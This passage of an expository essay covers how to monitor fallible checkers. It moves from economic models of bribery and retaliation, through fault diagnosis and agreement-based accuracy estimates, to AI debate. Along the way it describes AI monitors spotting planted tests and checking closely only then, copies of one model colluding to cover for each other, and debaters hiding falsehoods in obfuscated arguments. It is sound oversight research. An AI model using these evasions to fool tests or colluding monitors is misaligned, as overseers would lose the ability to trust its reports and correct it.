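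Rahman concedes the weakness but replies that the two need not share the information, since Robinson could ignore anything Friday told him. However, they both do better if Robinson believes Friday. Rahman also gives more elaborate payments under which Friday would be no worse off lying to Robinson. Even these can't stop Robinson from paying Friday for the truth, although a second worker would let the owner design payments that resist collusion. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, adds that the owner and Friday might collude instead, perhaps by misstating Friday's instructions and sharing what Robinson loses.

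### Bribes along a monitoring chain

Strulovici asks whether further monitors could keep the earlier ones honest. He is sceptical of Hurwicz's circle because each guard has some indirect control over his own guard, which makes collusion tempting. He studies a chain in which every monitor is a new person.

The first person decides whether to commit a crime. Monitor 1 can investigate him at a cost, and an investigation of a guilty person succeeds with a fixed probability. Monitor 1 then either accuses him or reports finding nothing, which closes the case. If monitor 1 makes an accusation, monitor 2 can investigate whether it was based on evidence, and may then accuse monitor 1 of making it up. Monitor 3 can investigate monitor 2's accusation, and so on. An accuser receives a reward, and the person accused pays a fine.

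A monitor who discovers wrongdoing can offer to hide it for a bribe. He refuses to collude only if

R(n) ≥ P(n−1) + α(n+1) × P(n).

R(n) is monitor n's reward for exposing the previous monitor, and P(n−1) is the fine the previous monitor would then pay. P(n) is the fine monitor n would pay if the next monitor accused him, and α(n+1) is the chance that the next monitor does so wrongly. Suppose both fines are 10 and the chance of a wrongful accusation is 10 percent. To prevent bribery, the reward has to be at least 11. If it were 8, honest reporting would be worth 7 to monitor n after subtracting the expected fine of 1. The previous monitor would pay up to 10 for silence, so any bribe between 7 and 10 would leave neither of them worse off.

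A reward that large also tempts the monitor to accuse without investigating. To prevent this, the expected fine for a false accusation must be at least as large as the reward. But the next monitor may not detect the false accusation, so the fine itself must be larger than the reward. The next monitor's reward must be at least as large as that fine, or he will take a bribe to stay silent. So each monitor needs a larger reward than the one before.

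Strulovici derives a minimum growth factor for each round:

G = 1 / (λx + 1 − x).

Here λ is the chance that an investigation detects wrongdoing, and x is the cost of an investigation divided by the largest reward available. If λ is 0.8 and x is 0.1, G is 1/0.98, or about 1.02, so rewards must rise by about 2 percent a round. At that rate, the reward doubles in about 35 rounds. Even a reward that began at the cost of an investigation, a tenth of the maximum, would pass the maximum within about 114 rounds.

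At that point truthful investigation is no longer possible. The previous monitor has no honest check to fear, so he has no reason to investigate either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier monitor, back to monitor 1. Strulovici's theorem is that if detection is imperfect and rewards are capped, nobody investigates truthfully in any equilibrium without collusion.

The theorem is less alarming for a real institution than it first appears, because it requires monitor 1 to reason backwards from a case with more than a hundred accusations in succession, which would almost never occur. It also assumes that a case closes whenever a monitor reports finding nothing. In an extension, Strulovici lets the next monitor investigate those reports too, but he proves the result only for detection rates below one half. Whether truthful investigation can survive at a detection rate of 0.8 remains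 open.

Strulovici assumes that monitors have no ethical motives, and he takes the theorem as evidence that institutions need some people who have them, whom Hurwicz called intervenors. Even one monitor known to refuse bribes and investigate honestly might give earlier monitors a reason to act honestly too.

### Protecting a monitor from retaliation

An official can also silence a monitor with threats, which may cost him nothing if she gives in. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models an official who may be corrupt, a monitor who knows whether he is, and a principal who relies on the monitor's reports. The official never sees the reports, but he sees whether the principal intervenes.

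If the principal intervenes only after a complaint, every intervention exposes the monitor as its source. The official can threaten severe retaliation after any intervention, and he rarely has to carry it out because the monitor stays silent and no intervention follows. The principal then hears no complaints and can't tell whether the official is honest or has scared the monitor into silence. Chassang and Padró i Miquel cite eBay, where 99.1 percent of feedback in one analysis was positive, as an example of a feedback system that retaliatory threats had made almost uninformative.

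Their solution is to intervene sometimes when the monitor hasn't complained, and not always when she has. She can then plausibly deny that she caused an intervention. In one of their examples, a corrupt official gains 5 from corruption and loses 10 if there is an intervention. The payoffs they give imply that the best policy is to intervene in 50 percent of cases where the monitor complains and about 5 percent where she doesn't.

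At these rates, an official who lets the monitor complain has an expected loss of 5 (half of 10), which wipes out his gain. Silencing her doesn't help, because interventions still happen about 5 percent of the time. Each time, he loses 10 from the intervention and about 87 from having to carry out his threat, so his expected loss is again about 5.

This protection requires the principal to intervene against some people whom nobody has accused. Deniability also protects a malicious monitor who makes false complaints. Chassang and Padró i Miquel therefore suggest a gradual approach for principals who don't know everyone's motives. The principal first makes deniability strong enough that monitors complain, then raises both intervention rates while keeping the ratio between them constant.

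Rahman uses randomness to motivate a monitor to check on the worker, and his main model assumes that the two make no side deals. Chassang and Padró i Miquel use randomness to hide what the monitor reported, and their model assumes that checking takes her no effort. A monitor may well be both lazy and afraid to report, and a scheme for her would need elements of both approaches.

### Peer discipline

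Levine and Modica (2016), in *Peer discipline and incentives within groups*, analyse when the members of a circle like Hurwicz's would choose to monitor each other. A group first agrees on a rule, such as that everyone will contribute to a shared project. A series of audits may follow, in which each member can audit a neighbour. In the first audit, members check whether their neighbour followed the rule, and in each later one, they check whether their neighbour carried out the previous audit. A member who receives a bad result is given a fixed punishment, such as exclusion.

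Nobody knows in advance which round will be the last, so no auditor can safely skip the work. The group chooses the chance of another round. Suppose the effort of an audit is a tenth as bad for the auditor as the punishment, and that an auditor who does the work gets a bad result 20 percent of the time through bad luck, while one who skips it gets a bad result 70 percent of the time. Skipping saves the auditor effort equivalent to 0.1 of a punishment, but raises the risk of punishment by 50 percentage points if another round happens. The chance of another round therefore has to be at least 0.1/0.5, or 20 percent. A higher chance would only waste effort and punish more unlucky people, so the group should choose exactly 20 percent.

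If auditing costs too much or reveals too little, the required chance rises to 100 percent or more and the scheme fails. Levine and Modica find that when the scheme works, it can get everyone in a group of any size to contribute to a sufficiently valuable project. Unlike Rahman's scheme, theirs doesn't need an owner who can commit to a contract.

Levine and Modica's basic model leaves out bribes between neighbours, so it doesn't answer Strulovici's objection to circles. It also shows only that a group can enforce its own rule. Their examples of such groups include criminal gangs, whose internal discipline doesn't benefit anyone outside them.

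### From paid people to trained models

These economists wrote about people and organisations. Of their work, Rahman's arithmetic about guessing carries over most easily to AI. A developer could train an AI reviewer on a mixture of drafts with planted errors and drafts known to be clean, and set the rewards so that reading the drafts scores better than approving or flagging them all. Closer checking takes an AI more computation, much as it takes a person more effort. The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* checked more when it expected more errors, so the frequency of planted errors may affect how closely such a system checks.

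Payment carries over less well to AI models. Bob counts the till tonight because he wants tonight's wage, but an AI model in use normally receives nothing for an individual report and behaves as its training has shaped it to. Planted tests during use can show people whether to retrain or replace the model, but they don't motivate it as a wage motivates Bob. Very rare tests with very large rewards are also less promising in training. If an owner promises Robinson 1,000 for a case that comes up once in a thousand, Robinson can understand the offer before he has ever earned the money. A model that learns from its rewards would have very few such cases to learn from.

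The tests must still be secret. Bob can't distinguish the money Ann took from any other shortage, but an AI system might learn to recognise planted errors and check carefully only what looks like a test. Its test score would then be a poor guide to its ordinary work.

Whether AI monitors have ethical motives is an empirical question, so it would be a mistake to borrow Strulovici's assumption that they have none without testing it. Developers try to train models to be honest, and a reliably honest model would be an intervenor in Hurwicz's sense, but it is hard to find out whether the training worked. Intimidation is probably a greater problem for human monitors than for AI ones. Wang and colleagues noted that an AI reviewer has no career for an angry author to damage. The insurer's analyst, however, might hesitate to criticise a fraud filter that her manager bought.

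Collusion could be easier between AI systems than between people. In Strulovici's model, two people hide a discovery when hiding it makes them better off together, and they need a bribe to share the gain. Two copies of one AI model might have the same aims, and then neither would need a bribe to protect the other. Random instructions still offer some protection against collusion, because even an exact copy of Friday can't deduce the result of a coin toss it hasn't seen. But the copy might pick up hints in Friday's work that no person would notice.

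Strulovici assumes that each investigation has a fresh chance of success, so if one monitor misses a lie, the next may still catch it by investigating. Using copies as monitors also weakens this assumption, because they may all miss the same lie for the same reason. In that case, a longer chain or a larger circle would add to the cost without making detection more likely.

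## Logic and statistics: what two checkers can show without an answer key

Planted tests work because whoever plants them knows the right answers. In much ordinary work nobody knows them, so the only evidence about two fallible monitors is what each concluded about the same cases or about the other. Computer engineers faced this problem in the 1960s, when they wanted machines with many parts to diagnose their own faults.

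### Units that test each other

Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966), in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, modelled a machine as a set of units that test one another and judge each other sound or faulty. A sound unit always gives the correct verdict, but a faulty unit may give either verdict, whatever the truth. The engineer sees all the verdicts and has to work out which to believe. The model was published in 1967, and Ahlswede and Aydinian later applied it to networks of processors in *On diagnosability of large multiprocessor networks*.

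Suppose there are only two units, A and B, and each tests the other. Four pairs of verdicts are possible:

| A's verdict on B | B's verdict on A | States that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sound | Both sound, or both faulty |
| Sound | Faulty | A faulty, B either sound or faulty |
| Faulty | Sound | B faulty, A either sound or faulty |
| Faulty | Faulty | Only A faulty, only B faulty, or both faulty |

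If A passes B and B fails A, then A must be faulty. If A were sound, its verdict that B is sound would be correct, and so would B's verdict that A is faulty, which is a contradiction. If each fails the other, at least one is faulty, but the verdicts don't show whether it is A, B or both. Knowing that at most one is faulty doesn't help, because the verdicts would be the same whichever one it was. Settling the matter requires evidence from outside the pair.

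Preparata and colleagues proved that locating up to t faulty units takes at least 2t + 1 units. With only 2t, half could be faulty, and each half might pass all its own members and fail all the others. The verdicts would then be the same whichever half was faulty. If 2t + 1 units all test each other, at least t + 1 are sound, and these will all pass one another. A loop of units that pass each other must be either entirely sound or entirely faulty, and a loop of t + 1 must be sound because at most t units are faulty. An engineer who finds such a loop can trust its members' verdicts on the remaining units.

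Three units and three tests are therefore enough to locate a single fault. Suppose A tests B, B tests C and C tests A. If A is faulty, B passes C and C fails A, while A could either pass or fail B. The first two results are enough to identify A. If C were the faulty unit, B would be sound and would have failed C. If B were the faulty unit, C would be sound and would have passed A.

The reasoning fails if there are more faults than the engineer assumed. Suppose B and C are both faulty and A is sound. If B passes C and C fails A, the engineer, still assuming a single fault, will conclude that A is faulty and remove the only sound unit. An insurer could make a similar mistake if it added a second copy of its AI system to break ties between the first copy and the analyst, since the two copies would share any flaw.

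In the model, each unit is also either wholly reliable or wholly worthless. People and AI systems usually get some cases right and others wrong, so it matters how often they err and whether they err on the same cases.

### How much agreement is worth

Suppose the insurer's analyst and its AI system each say whether a claim is fraudulent. The analyst is right 80 percent of the time and the AI system 90 percent. If their errors are independent, both are right on 72 percent of claims (0.8 × 0.9) and both are wrong on 2 percent (0.2 × 0.1). Two wrong answers to a yes/no question always match, so the two agree on 74 percent of claims, and they are right on 72 of every 74 claims where they agree.

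Now suppose that some claims mislead both of them, and that they are wrong together on 8 percent. Their individual accuracies haven't changed. The two situations compare as follows for every 100 claims:

| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 78 |
| Only the AI system right | 18 | 12 |
| Only the analyst right | 8 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 8 |
| They agree | 74 | 86 |
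| Share of agreed answers that are right | 97 percent | 91 percent |

When the analyst's and the AI system's errors are correlated, the two agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. An answer they share is then right 91 percent of the time, hardly more often than the AI system's answer alone. The analyst's disagreement exposes eight of the AI system's ten errors when their errors are independent, but only two when they are correlated.

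The head of claims sees only the agreement rate, which is 86 percent. If she assumes that the two checkers are equally good and err independently, she will calculate that each is right about 92 percent of the time and that the answers they agree on are right 99 percent of the time. Those answers are actually wrong about fourteen times as often as she thinks.

Checkers can err together because they have read the same material, as the supervisors did in Wang and colleagues' peer-review trial, or because some cases are hard for everybody. Two AI models may also have learned the same mistake from similar training text.

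Disagreement supports a more certain conclusion than agreement does. When two parties give different answers to a yes/no question, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 14 of 100 claims, they have made at least 14 errors between them, so at least one of them made 7 or more. This holds whether or not their errors are correlated.

### Alarms that need no answer key

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, develops this reasoning into a test for AI models that grade other AI models. The user states how accurate every judge has to be. A program then checks every possible answer key to see whether all the judges could have met that requirement, given the grades they gave. If no key allows it, at least one judge has fallen short, and the program raises an alarm.

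The judges' answer totals alone rule out many possibilities. Suppose a judge answers ten questions with four a's and six b's. Without these totals, there are 286 possible combinations of how many a's the key contains and how many a's and b's the judge got right. The totals reduce these to 35. For example, if only one of the judge's six b's was right, the other five should have been a's, so if the key contains seven a's, the judge got exactly two of them right.

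The main demonstration uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which a judge reads two chatbots' answers to the same question and chooses A, B or a tie. One judge was GPT-4 and the other was a panel of the benchmark's authors, whose votes Corrada-Emmanuel combined. He used the majority vote of other human experts on the same comparisons as an answer key, but did not include it in the alarm's input. The panel chose A 5 times, B 10 times and a tie 10 times. GPT-4 chose A 4 times, B 18 times and a tie 3 times.

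Suppose the user requires each judge to be right on at least 70 percent of the cases of each kind. GPT-4 chose A only 4 times, so it can meet the requirement only if the key contains at most 5 A's, since 4 out of 6 would be 67 percent. By the same reasoning, the panel chose B only 10 times, so the key can contain at most 14 B's, and GPT-4 chose a tie only 3 times, so the key can contain at most 4 ties. These limits add up to 23 cases, but there were 25. No answer key lets both judges meet the requirement, so the alarm goes off.

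Corrada-Emmanuel sets the requirement at 50 percent and reports that the alarm goes off there as well. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (2025), he says it goes off at any requirement above 46 percent. His counts contradict both claims. If the answer key had 6 A's, 15 B's and 4 ties, the votes he lists would be consistent with the panel being right on 5, 10 and 4 of these, and GPT-4 on 4, 15 and 3. Both judges would then be right at least two thirds of the time on every kind of case. The alarm's logic is sound, but on these votes it can't prove that anything is wrong unless the requirement is above two thirds.

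This makes the alarm weaker than he suggests. By the experts' verdicts, the panel was right on only 25 percent of the cases where A was better, and GPT-4 was right on only 14 percent of the ties. Both failed the 50 percent requirement, but their disagreements were not enough to show it.

Corrada-Emmanuel notes that the alarm also can't detect an error on which the judges agree, because an answer key that matches their shared answers always remains possible. Experts who have agreed on a mistaken key therefore won't set it off. Nor can the alarm show which judge falls short, since it may be a different judge under each possible key. He compares it to a smoke alarm, which doesn't show what is burning or how to put it out. He adds that the test itself may be at fault, because some questions have no correct answer.

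Comparing the judges' answers case by case can reveal more than comparing their totals. Two judges might each report ten A's and ten ties, yet never give the same answer to the same question. Corrada-Emmanuel shows how to include these case-by-case patterns. The method assumes nothing about whether the judges' errors are correlated, because it considers every possible answer key, including those under which the judges made the same mistakes. For the same reason, it can only rule out possibilities and can't estimate either judge's accuracy.

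### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Estimating accuracy requires at least three graders and a further assumption. The arithmetic is simpler if we express accuracy as a margin over guessing, which is twice the accuracy minus 1. The analyst's 80 percent becomes 0.6 and the AI system's 90 percent becomes 0.8. If their errors are independent, the product of their margins is the margin for their agreement rate. Here the product is 0.48, which corresponds to 74 percent agreement.

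With two graders, we observe one number, the agreement margin, but have two unknowns, their accuracies. A margin of 0.48 could come from accuracies of 80 and 90 percent, but also from 75 and 98 percent (0.5 × 0.96). No amount of data on the same two graders would show which pair is right.

A third grader makes a solution possible. Suppose an outside consultant is right 70 percent of the time, a margin of 0.4. The consultant will agree with the analyst on 62 percent of claims and with the AI system on 66 percent. The three agreement margins are then 0.48, 0.24 and 0.32, and the analyst's own margin follows from them:

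√(0.48 × 0.24 / 0.32) = 0.6

So the head of claims can recover the analyst's 80 percent without knowing the truth about any claim. But she must assume that the graders do better than guessing, because accuracies of 20, 10 and 30 percent would produce the same agreement rates. Reversing every answer in the key leaves those rates unchanged. The equations that relate agreement rates to accuracies are called agreement equations. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell derived them in 2014, and Corrada-Emmanuel treats them as a precursor of his own logic.

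The best-known method comes from an older paper, *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979). It estimates how often the people who compile patient records make mistakes, without needing a record of each patient's true condition. The method starts with a rough guess at the true answers, such as the majority view, and estimates each observer's error rates against that guess. It then revises the guess by giving more weight to observers who appear reliable, and repeats these steps until the figures settle. Each observer can have different error rates for different kinds of answer, so the method can represent a doctor who often misses a disease but rarely reports one that isn't there.

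The standard form of Dawid and Skene's method assumes that, for a given true answer, one observer's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Suppose the insurer replaces the consultant with a second AI system that is also right 90 percent of the time. The analyst's errors are independent of both systems' errors, but the two systems are wrong together on 8 percent of claims. The systems agree with each other on 96 percent of claims, and each agrees with the analyst on 74 percent. With these rates, the formula above gives an accuracy of 98 percent for each AI system and 75 percent for the analyst, when the true figures are 90 and 80 percent.

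The mistake favours graders that resemble each other. The formula counts the two systems' agreement as evidence that both are right, so it lowers the analyst's score when she disagrees with them, even on claims where she is right and they are both wrong. An organisation that used these scores to decide whose opinion counts would gradually rely more on its AI systems and less on the one person who could catch their shared errors.

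More data from the same graders won't correct this, but a small answer key may. In the earlier example, the insurer could fully investigate 100 of the claims on which the analyst and the AI system agree. It should find about 3 mistakes if their errors are independent, and about 9 if they are wrong together on 8 percent of all claims. The sample has to come from the agreed claims, which most organisations would see the least reason to check.

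### Exchanging estimates until they agree

Two parties can also respond to each other's judgments. In *Agreeing to disagree* (1976), Aumann proved that if two people start with the same beliefs and update them rationally, they can't hold different probabilities for an event once those probabilities are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. The result holds even if the two have seen different evidence. Later work turned it into a procedure in which the parties take turns stating their current estimates. These estimates can convey information about evidence that the parties don't share directly. For example, if the AI system gives an estimate of 80 percent where the analyst expected 30, she can infer that it probably has evidence she lacks.

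Real people and AI systems don't start with identical beliefs or calculate perfectly. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces these assumptions with a form of calibration. In its example, a doctor and a predictive model use different information to assess each patient. The doctor can observe how the patient reacts to touch, while the model has learned from far more cases. The model gives an estimate, the doctor replies with another, and they continue until their estimates are close enough.

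Each party has to be calibrated given what the other has just said. Among patients for whom the doctor has just said 40 percent and the model replies with 60 percent, about 60 percent should turn out to have the condition. Collina and colleagues call this conversation calibration.

The condition guarantees progress. If the model moves away from the doctor's last estimate by some amount, and its new estimate is calibrated given that estimate, the average squared error falls by the square of that amount. Squared error on a probability starts no higher than 1 and can't go below 0, so large disagreements can't continue indefinitely. For all but a share δ of cases, the parties come within ε of each other after at most

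1 / (ε² × δ)

rounds. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the limit is 1,000 rounds, which no doctor would sit through. It is a worst case, though, and the conversation can end whenever the two are close enough. If they exchange recommended treatments instead of numbers, with ε now measuring how much worse each considers the other's choice, the limit is 1 / (ε × δ), or 100 rounds.

The final estimates are also more accurate on average than the ones either party started with. But the procedure still needs an answer key. Both parties learn the true outcome after each case, and the algorithm that keeps the model calibrated depends on those outcomes. A hospital often learns eventually what was wrong with a patient, but an insurer that never investigates the claims it pays would have no outcomes to calibrate against.

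Agreement also doesn't mean that the parties have used everything they know. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) gives an example with two random bits that can be applied to the insurer. Suppose a claim is fraudulent exactly when the customer's statement contradicts the garage's log about whether the car was at the garage. The analyst sees only the statement and the AI system sees only the log, and each record is equally likely to be yes or no. Neither record alone gives any information about fraud, so both parties estimate a 50 percent chance of it. They agree immediately and have no reason to keep talking, although together they have enough information to be certain.

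Frongillo and colleagues prove that honest, rational parties who agree are also accurate if their information is substitutable. Information is substitutable when each party's evidence is worth less to someone who already has the other's, as with two reports of the same event. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) proves a similar result for any number of parties. But the information held by a person and an AI system may not be substitutable. People pair up with AI systems largely because each side knows things the other doesn't, and some of that knowledge may make sense only in combination.

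*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a less demanding condition. Whenever a model with access to both parties' information could do better than a constant guess, at least one party must be able to do slightly better than a constant guess using only its own information. When this condition holds, the paper's protocol leads to predictions as accurate as those of the best model in a chosen class, such as linear models, that uses everything both parties can see. The two insurance records fail this condition because neither record alone improves on a constant guess.

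What the parties tell each other matters too. Suppose an analyst's evidence puts the chance of fraud at 70 percent. The AI system adds its own evidence, which moves the figure to either 85 or 55 percent, and it would answer "fraud" in both cases. The analyst also holds another clue, whose meaning depends on what the AI system saw. If the figure is 55 percent, this clue may lower it to 45. She could then change her answer if she had heard the number, but if she hears only "fraud", she can't tell whether the figure is 85 or 55. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) calculate that, in a model with these figures, parties who exchange only their preferred answers settle on one their combined evidence doesn't support a quarter of the time.

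They then tried both kinds of message on language models. Two copies of a model each saw half the cells of a small maze and exchanged messages before choosing each move. For three of the four models, including GPT-5, stating probabilities worked no better than naming a move, and for the fourth, GPT-4.1-mini, it helped only a little. The stated probabilities were poorly calibrated, so Shi and colleagues trained a small program to correct each message, taking the previous one into account. After four rounds, pairs using the corrected probabilities solved at least twice as many mazes as pairs using the uncorrected ones.

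Some of that gain came from the layout of the mazes. Every maze ran from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97 percent of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that overrode any preference for up or left did about as well as the trained correction. For GPT-5, the trained correction did slightly better than the rule, so it had probably learned something beyond that rule.

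Shi and colleagues also tested what happens when one party drifts towards whatever the other has just said. They took small models trained on the mazes, made their messages overconfident, and pulled those messages towards the previous speaker's estimate. Performance got worse with each round of conversation, even though the estimates moved closer together. A correction based on both the current and the previous message restored performance almost completely. Someone watching only the gap between two estimates can't tell whether a party has given in or learned something.

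The experiment paired AI models with each other, so it doesn't show how a person would interpret such numbers or how easily anyone could correct a person's own numbers. It also started from an answer key, since Shi and colleagues trained their correction for the language models on 100 mazes whose solutions they already had.

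## The theory of debate: using an opponent as the monitor

When the analyst and the AI system disagree about a claim, their answers alone don't show which is wrong. Debate adds a judge, who may know less than either of them. The two sides argue until they reach a point small enough for the judge to settle. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly.

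### The rules of the game

Two AI debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and training rewards each debater for winning. After training, users can ask the model for its answer without running a debate.

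Each debater is the other's monitor. Rahman's restaurant owner had to design payments that made Bob want to count the till, but a debater already has a reason to look for the other's errors, because exposing one can win the game. The rules let both debaters give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting. In their example, a judge asks where to go on holiday, and Alice suggests Alaska while Bob suggests Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after Alice's objection would have chosen wrongly, so the debate should continue until one side has nothing left to say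 that could change the judge's mind.

The debaters follow one line of argument instead of listing every consideration for and against each destination, and a debater who abandons that line loses. If both always choose their strongest reply, the result of that line is evidence about all the lines they could have followed, so the debate can be short enough for a person to judge.

### A dispute over 1,024 steps

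Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the total cost of 1,024 insurance claims. The calculation adds one claim at a time to a running total, so it has 1,024 steps. Alice has falsified the step for claim 700, so every total she reports from that step on is wrong. The head of claims is the judge, but she doesn't have time to add up all the figures.

The debaters agree that the total starts at zero but disagree about where it ends. Alice must state the running total at the halfway point, after claim 512. If Bob accepts her figure, the error has to be in the second half, and if he disputes it, there is an error in the first half. They then repeat this on the half that contains the error.

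| Round | Alice states the total after claim | Bob's reply | Claims still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Accepts | 513 to 1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | Disputes | 513 to 768 |
| 3 | 640 | Accepts | 641 to 768 |
| 4 | 704 | Disputes | 641 to 704 |
| 5 | 672 | Accepts | 673 to 704 |
| 6 | 688 | Accepts | 689 to 704 |
| 7 | 696 | Accepts | 697 to 704 |
| 8 | 700 | Disputes | 697 to 700 |
| 9 | 698 | Accepts | 699 and 700 |
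| 10 | 699 | Accepts | 700 |

Alice and Bob now agree on the total after claim 699 and disagree on the total after claim 700. The judge does one addition and sees that Alice is wrong. Alice couldn't have avoided this by giving different intermediate totals, because a calculation that starts correctly and ends with a wrong total must contain a wrong step. If Alice had been honest and Bob had disputed her total, the judge would have found her addition correct and Bob would have lost.

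Each extra round doubles the length of the calculation the judge can handle, so 20 rounds are enough for about a million steps and 30 for about a billion. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below a very large limit, with a judge who only has to add, subtract and test a single number.

### What the proof shows and what it assumes

To prove a general result, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm whose number of steps can grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. With one adviser, this judge can decide the problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check once found, such as sudoku. With two debaters who play perfectly, it can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve when the same limit applies to its memory instead of its number of steps.

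PSPACE includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns. An adviser who claims a certain opening move wins has no known way to prove it in a document short enough to check, because the proof would have to cover every possible reply. Two perfect players can settle the question by playing the game, and the judge only has to check the rules and count the score. Researchers generally believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, although nobody has proved it.

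*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that cross-examination, in which a debater can question a saved copy of its opponent, raises the complexity class further, to NEXP. This class includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long.

Irving and colleagues call these results analogies because no real system plays perfectly. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge follows its instructions without error. The facts the debaters reveal must also be genuine. They can't usefully debate how a coin landed if the judge never sees the coin.

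### How much the judge has to read

Human attention is limited, so how much of a debate the judge must read matters. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures this as the smallest number of bits, or yes/no entries, the judge must read to reach the right verdict.

In their method, Alice writes down every intermediate result of the calculation, and Bob gives the location of one that he disputes. Specifying one of 1,024 steps takes ten bits, which is why ten replies from Bob were enough in the insurance example. For a calculation made of simple logical operations, the judge reads the location Bob gives, then Alice's result for that operation and its two inputs. The number of bits is therefore at most

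log₂(number of operations) + 3.

That is 13 bits for 1,024 operations and 23 for about a million. Alice's written record may be enormous, but the judge ignores nearly all of it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any problem a debate can settle with a tractable judge, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's size. For a million-bit input, the minimum is about 20 bits if the answer can depend on every bit of the input. The upper limit depends on the size of the calculation needed to check the debate, and a calculation of a trillion operations puts it at 43 bits. They are therefore too optimistic in concluding that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. Still, 43 bits is remarkably few, and letting the judge choose at random which bits to read could save only a few of them.

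But reading a bit is much easier than making most human judgments. The head of claims can check an addition quickly but may need an hour to decide whether a repair bill is reasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many judgments about human values a debate would need, and whether their result survives when debaters have limited computing power. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) addresses the first question by modelling human judgment as an oracle, which answers yes or no to any question, and looking for protocols that consult it rarely.

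### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Bob could expose Alice's error because he could add up the claims himself. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about physics problems and other questions. They found that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument that both sides know reaches a false conclusion, but in which neither can find the flaw. They call this an obfuscated argument.

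A dishonest debater can build an argument for a false answer by first choosing a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong. The debater argues that this claim implies the answer, then supports the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the argument probably contains enough false premises to support the false answer. The debater doesn't need to know which premises are false, and the opponent may not know either.

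Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians know is the product of smaller numbers that nobody has publicly identified. A dishonest debater claims that it has no smaller factors, and argues that there are none below some number X and none above it. One of these statements must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which one would be able to find the factors, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time.

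This example would probably not fool a judge who knew how hard it is to find factors. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss, because they looked like honest ones. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 50 at random has only a 5 percent chance of finding the mistake. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. Always believing the objector would make the judge reject long true arguments, and always believing the person making the argument would make her accept long false ones.

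Honest arguments can also be very delicate. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out one such argument, with about 30 claims. The largest disagreement over any claim at the ends of its branches was between roughly 100 percent and 96 percent confidence, and few judges could reliably tell which figure was better.

The problem limits what debate can guarantee. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only arguments small enough for that debater to check in full. They think many important decisions lack such an argument. An experienced physicist may know that an answer is wrong because it doesn't resemble the answers to hundreds of similar problems she has solved, but have no short way to prove this to a layperson.

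### Two ways to help the honest debater

For a restricted range of questions, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the need for unlimited computing power. It treats a task as a calculation that sometimes needs a person's judgment. One debater carries out the calculation and the other can dispute a step. An algorithm checks the disputed step and consults a person only when the step depends on human judgment. An honest debater can win with a tractable amount of work, even against an opponent with exponentially more computing power.

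The method also handles processes that involve chance. The 2018 halving method handled them poorly because a dishonest Alice could choose "random" events that were each plausible but together almost impossible. For instance, she could claim that a fair coin landed heads a hundred times in a row, and no single toss would look wrong.

Doubly-efficient debate requires the task to have a step-by-step solution that the honest debater can carry out. The insurer's sum clearly qualifies, but an expert's judgment based on long experience may not. The method therefore avoids obfuscated arguments mainly by excluding the questions where they arise.

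*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses the problem more directly by no longer requiring the opponent to locate the flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The opponent, called the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true. The prover then chooses an estimate to challenge and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

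Suppose a dishonest prover offers 100 claims, all of which must be true for the conclusion to hold. One is false, but neither side knows which. The estimator can give each claim a probability of 99 percent. If the claims are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is only 37 percent, which casts doubt on the conclusion. The prover can't reliably improve on these estimates because it doesn't know which claim is false.

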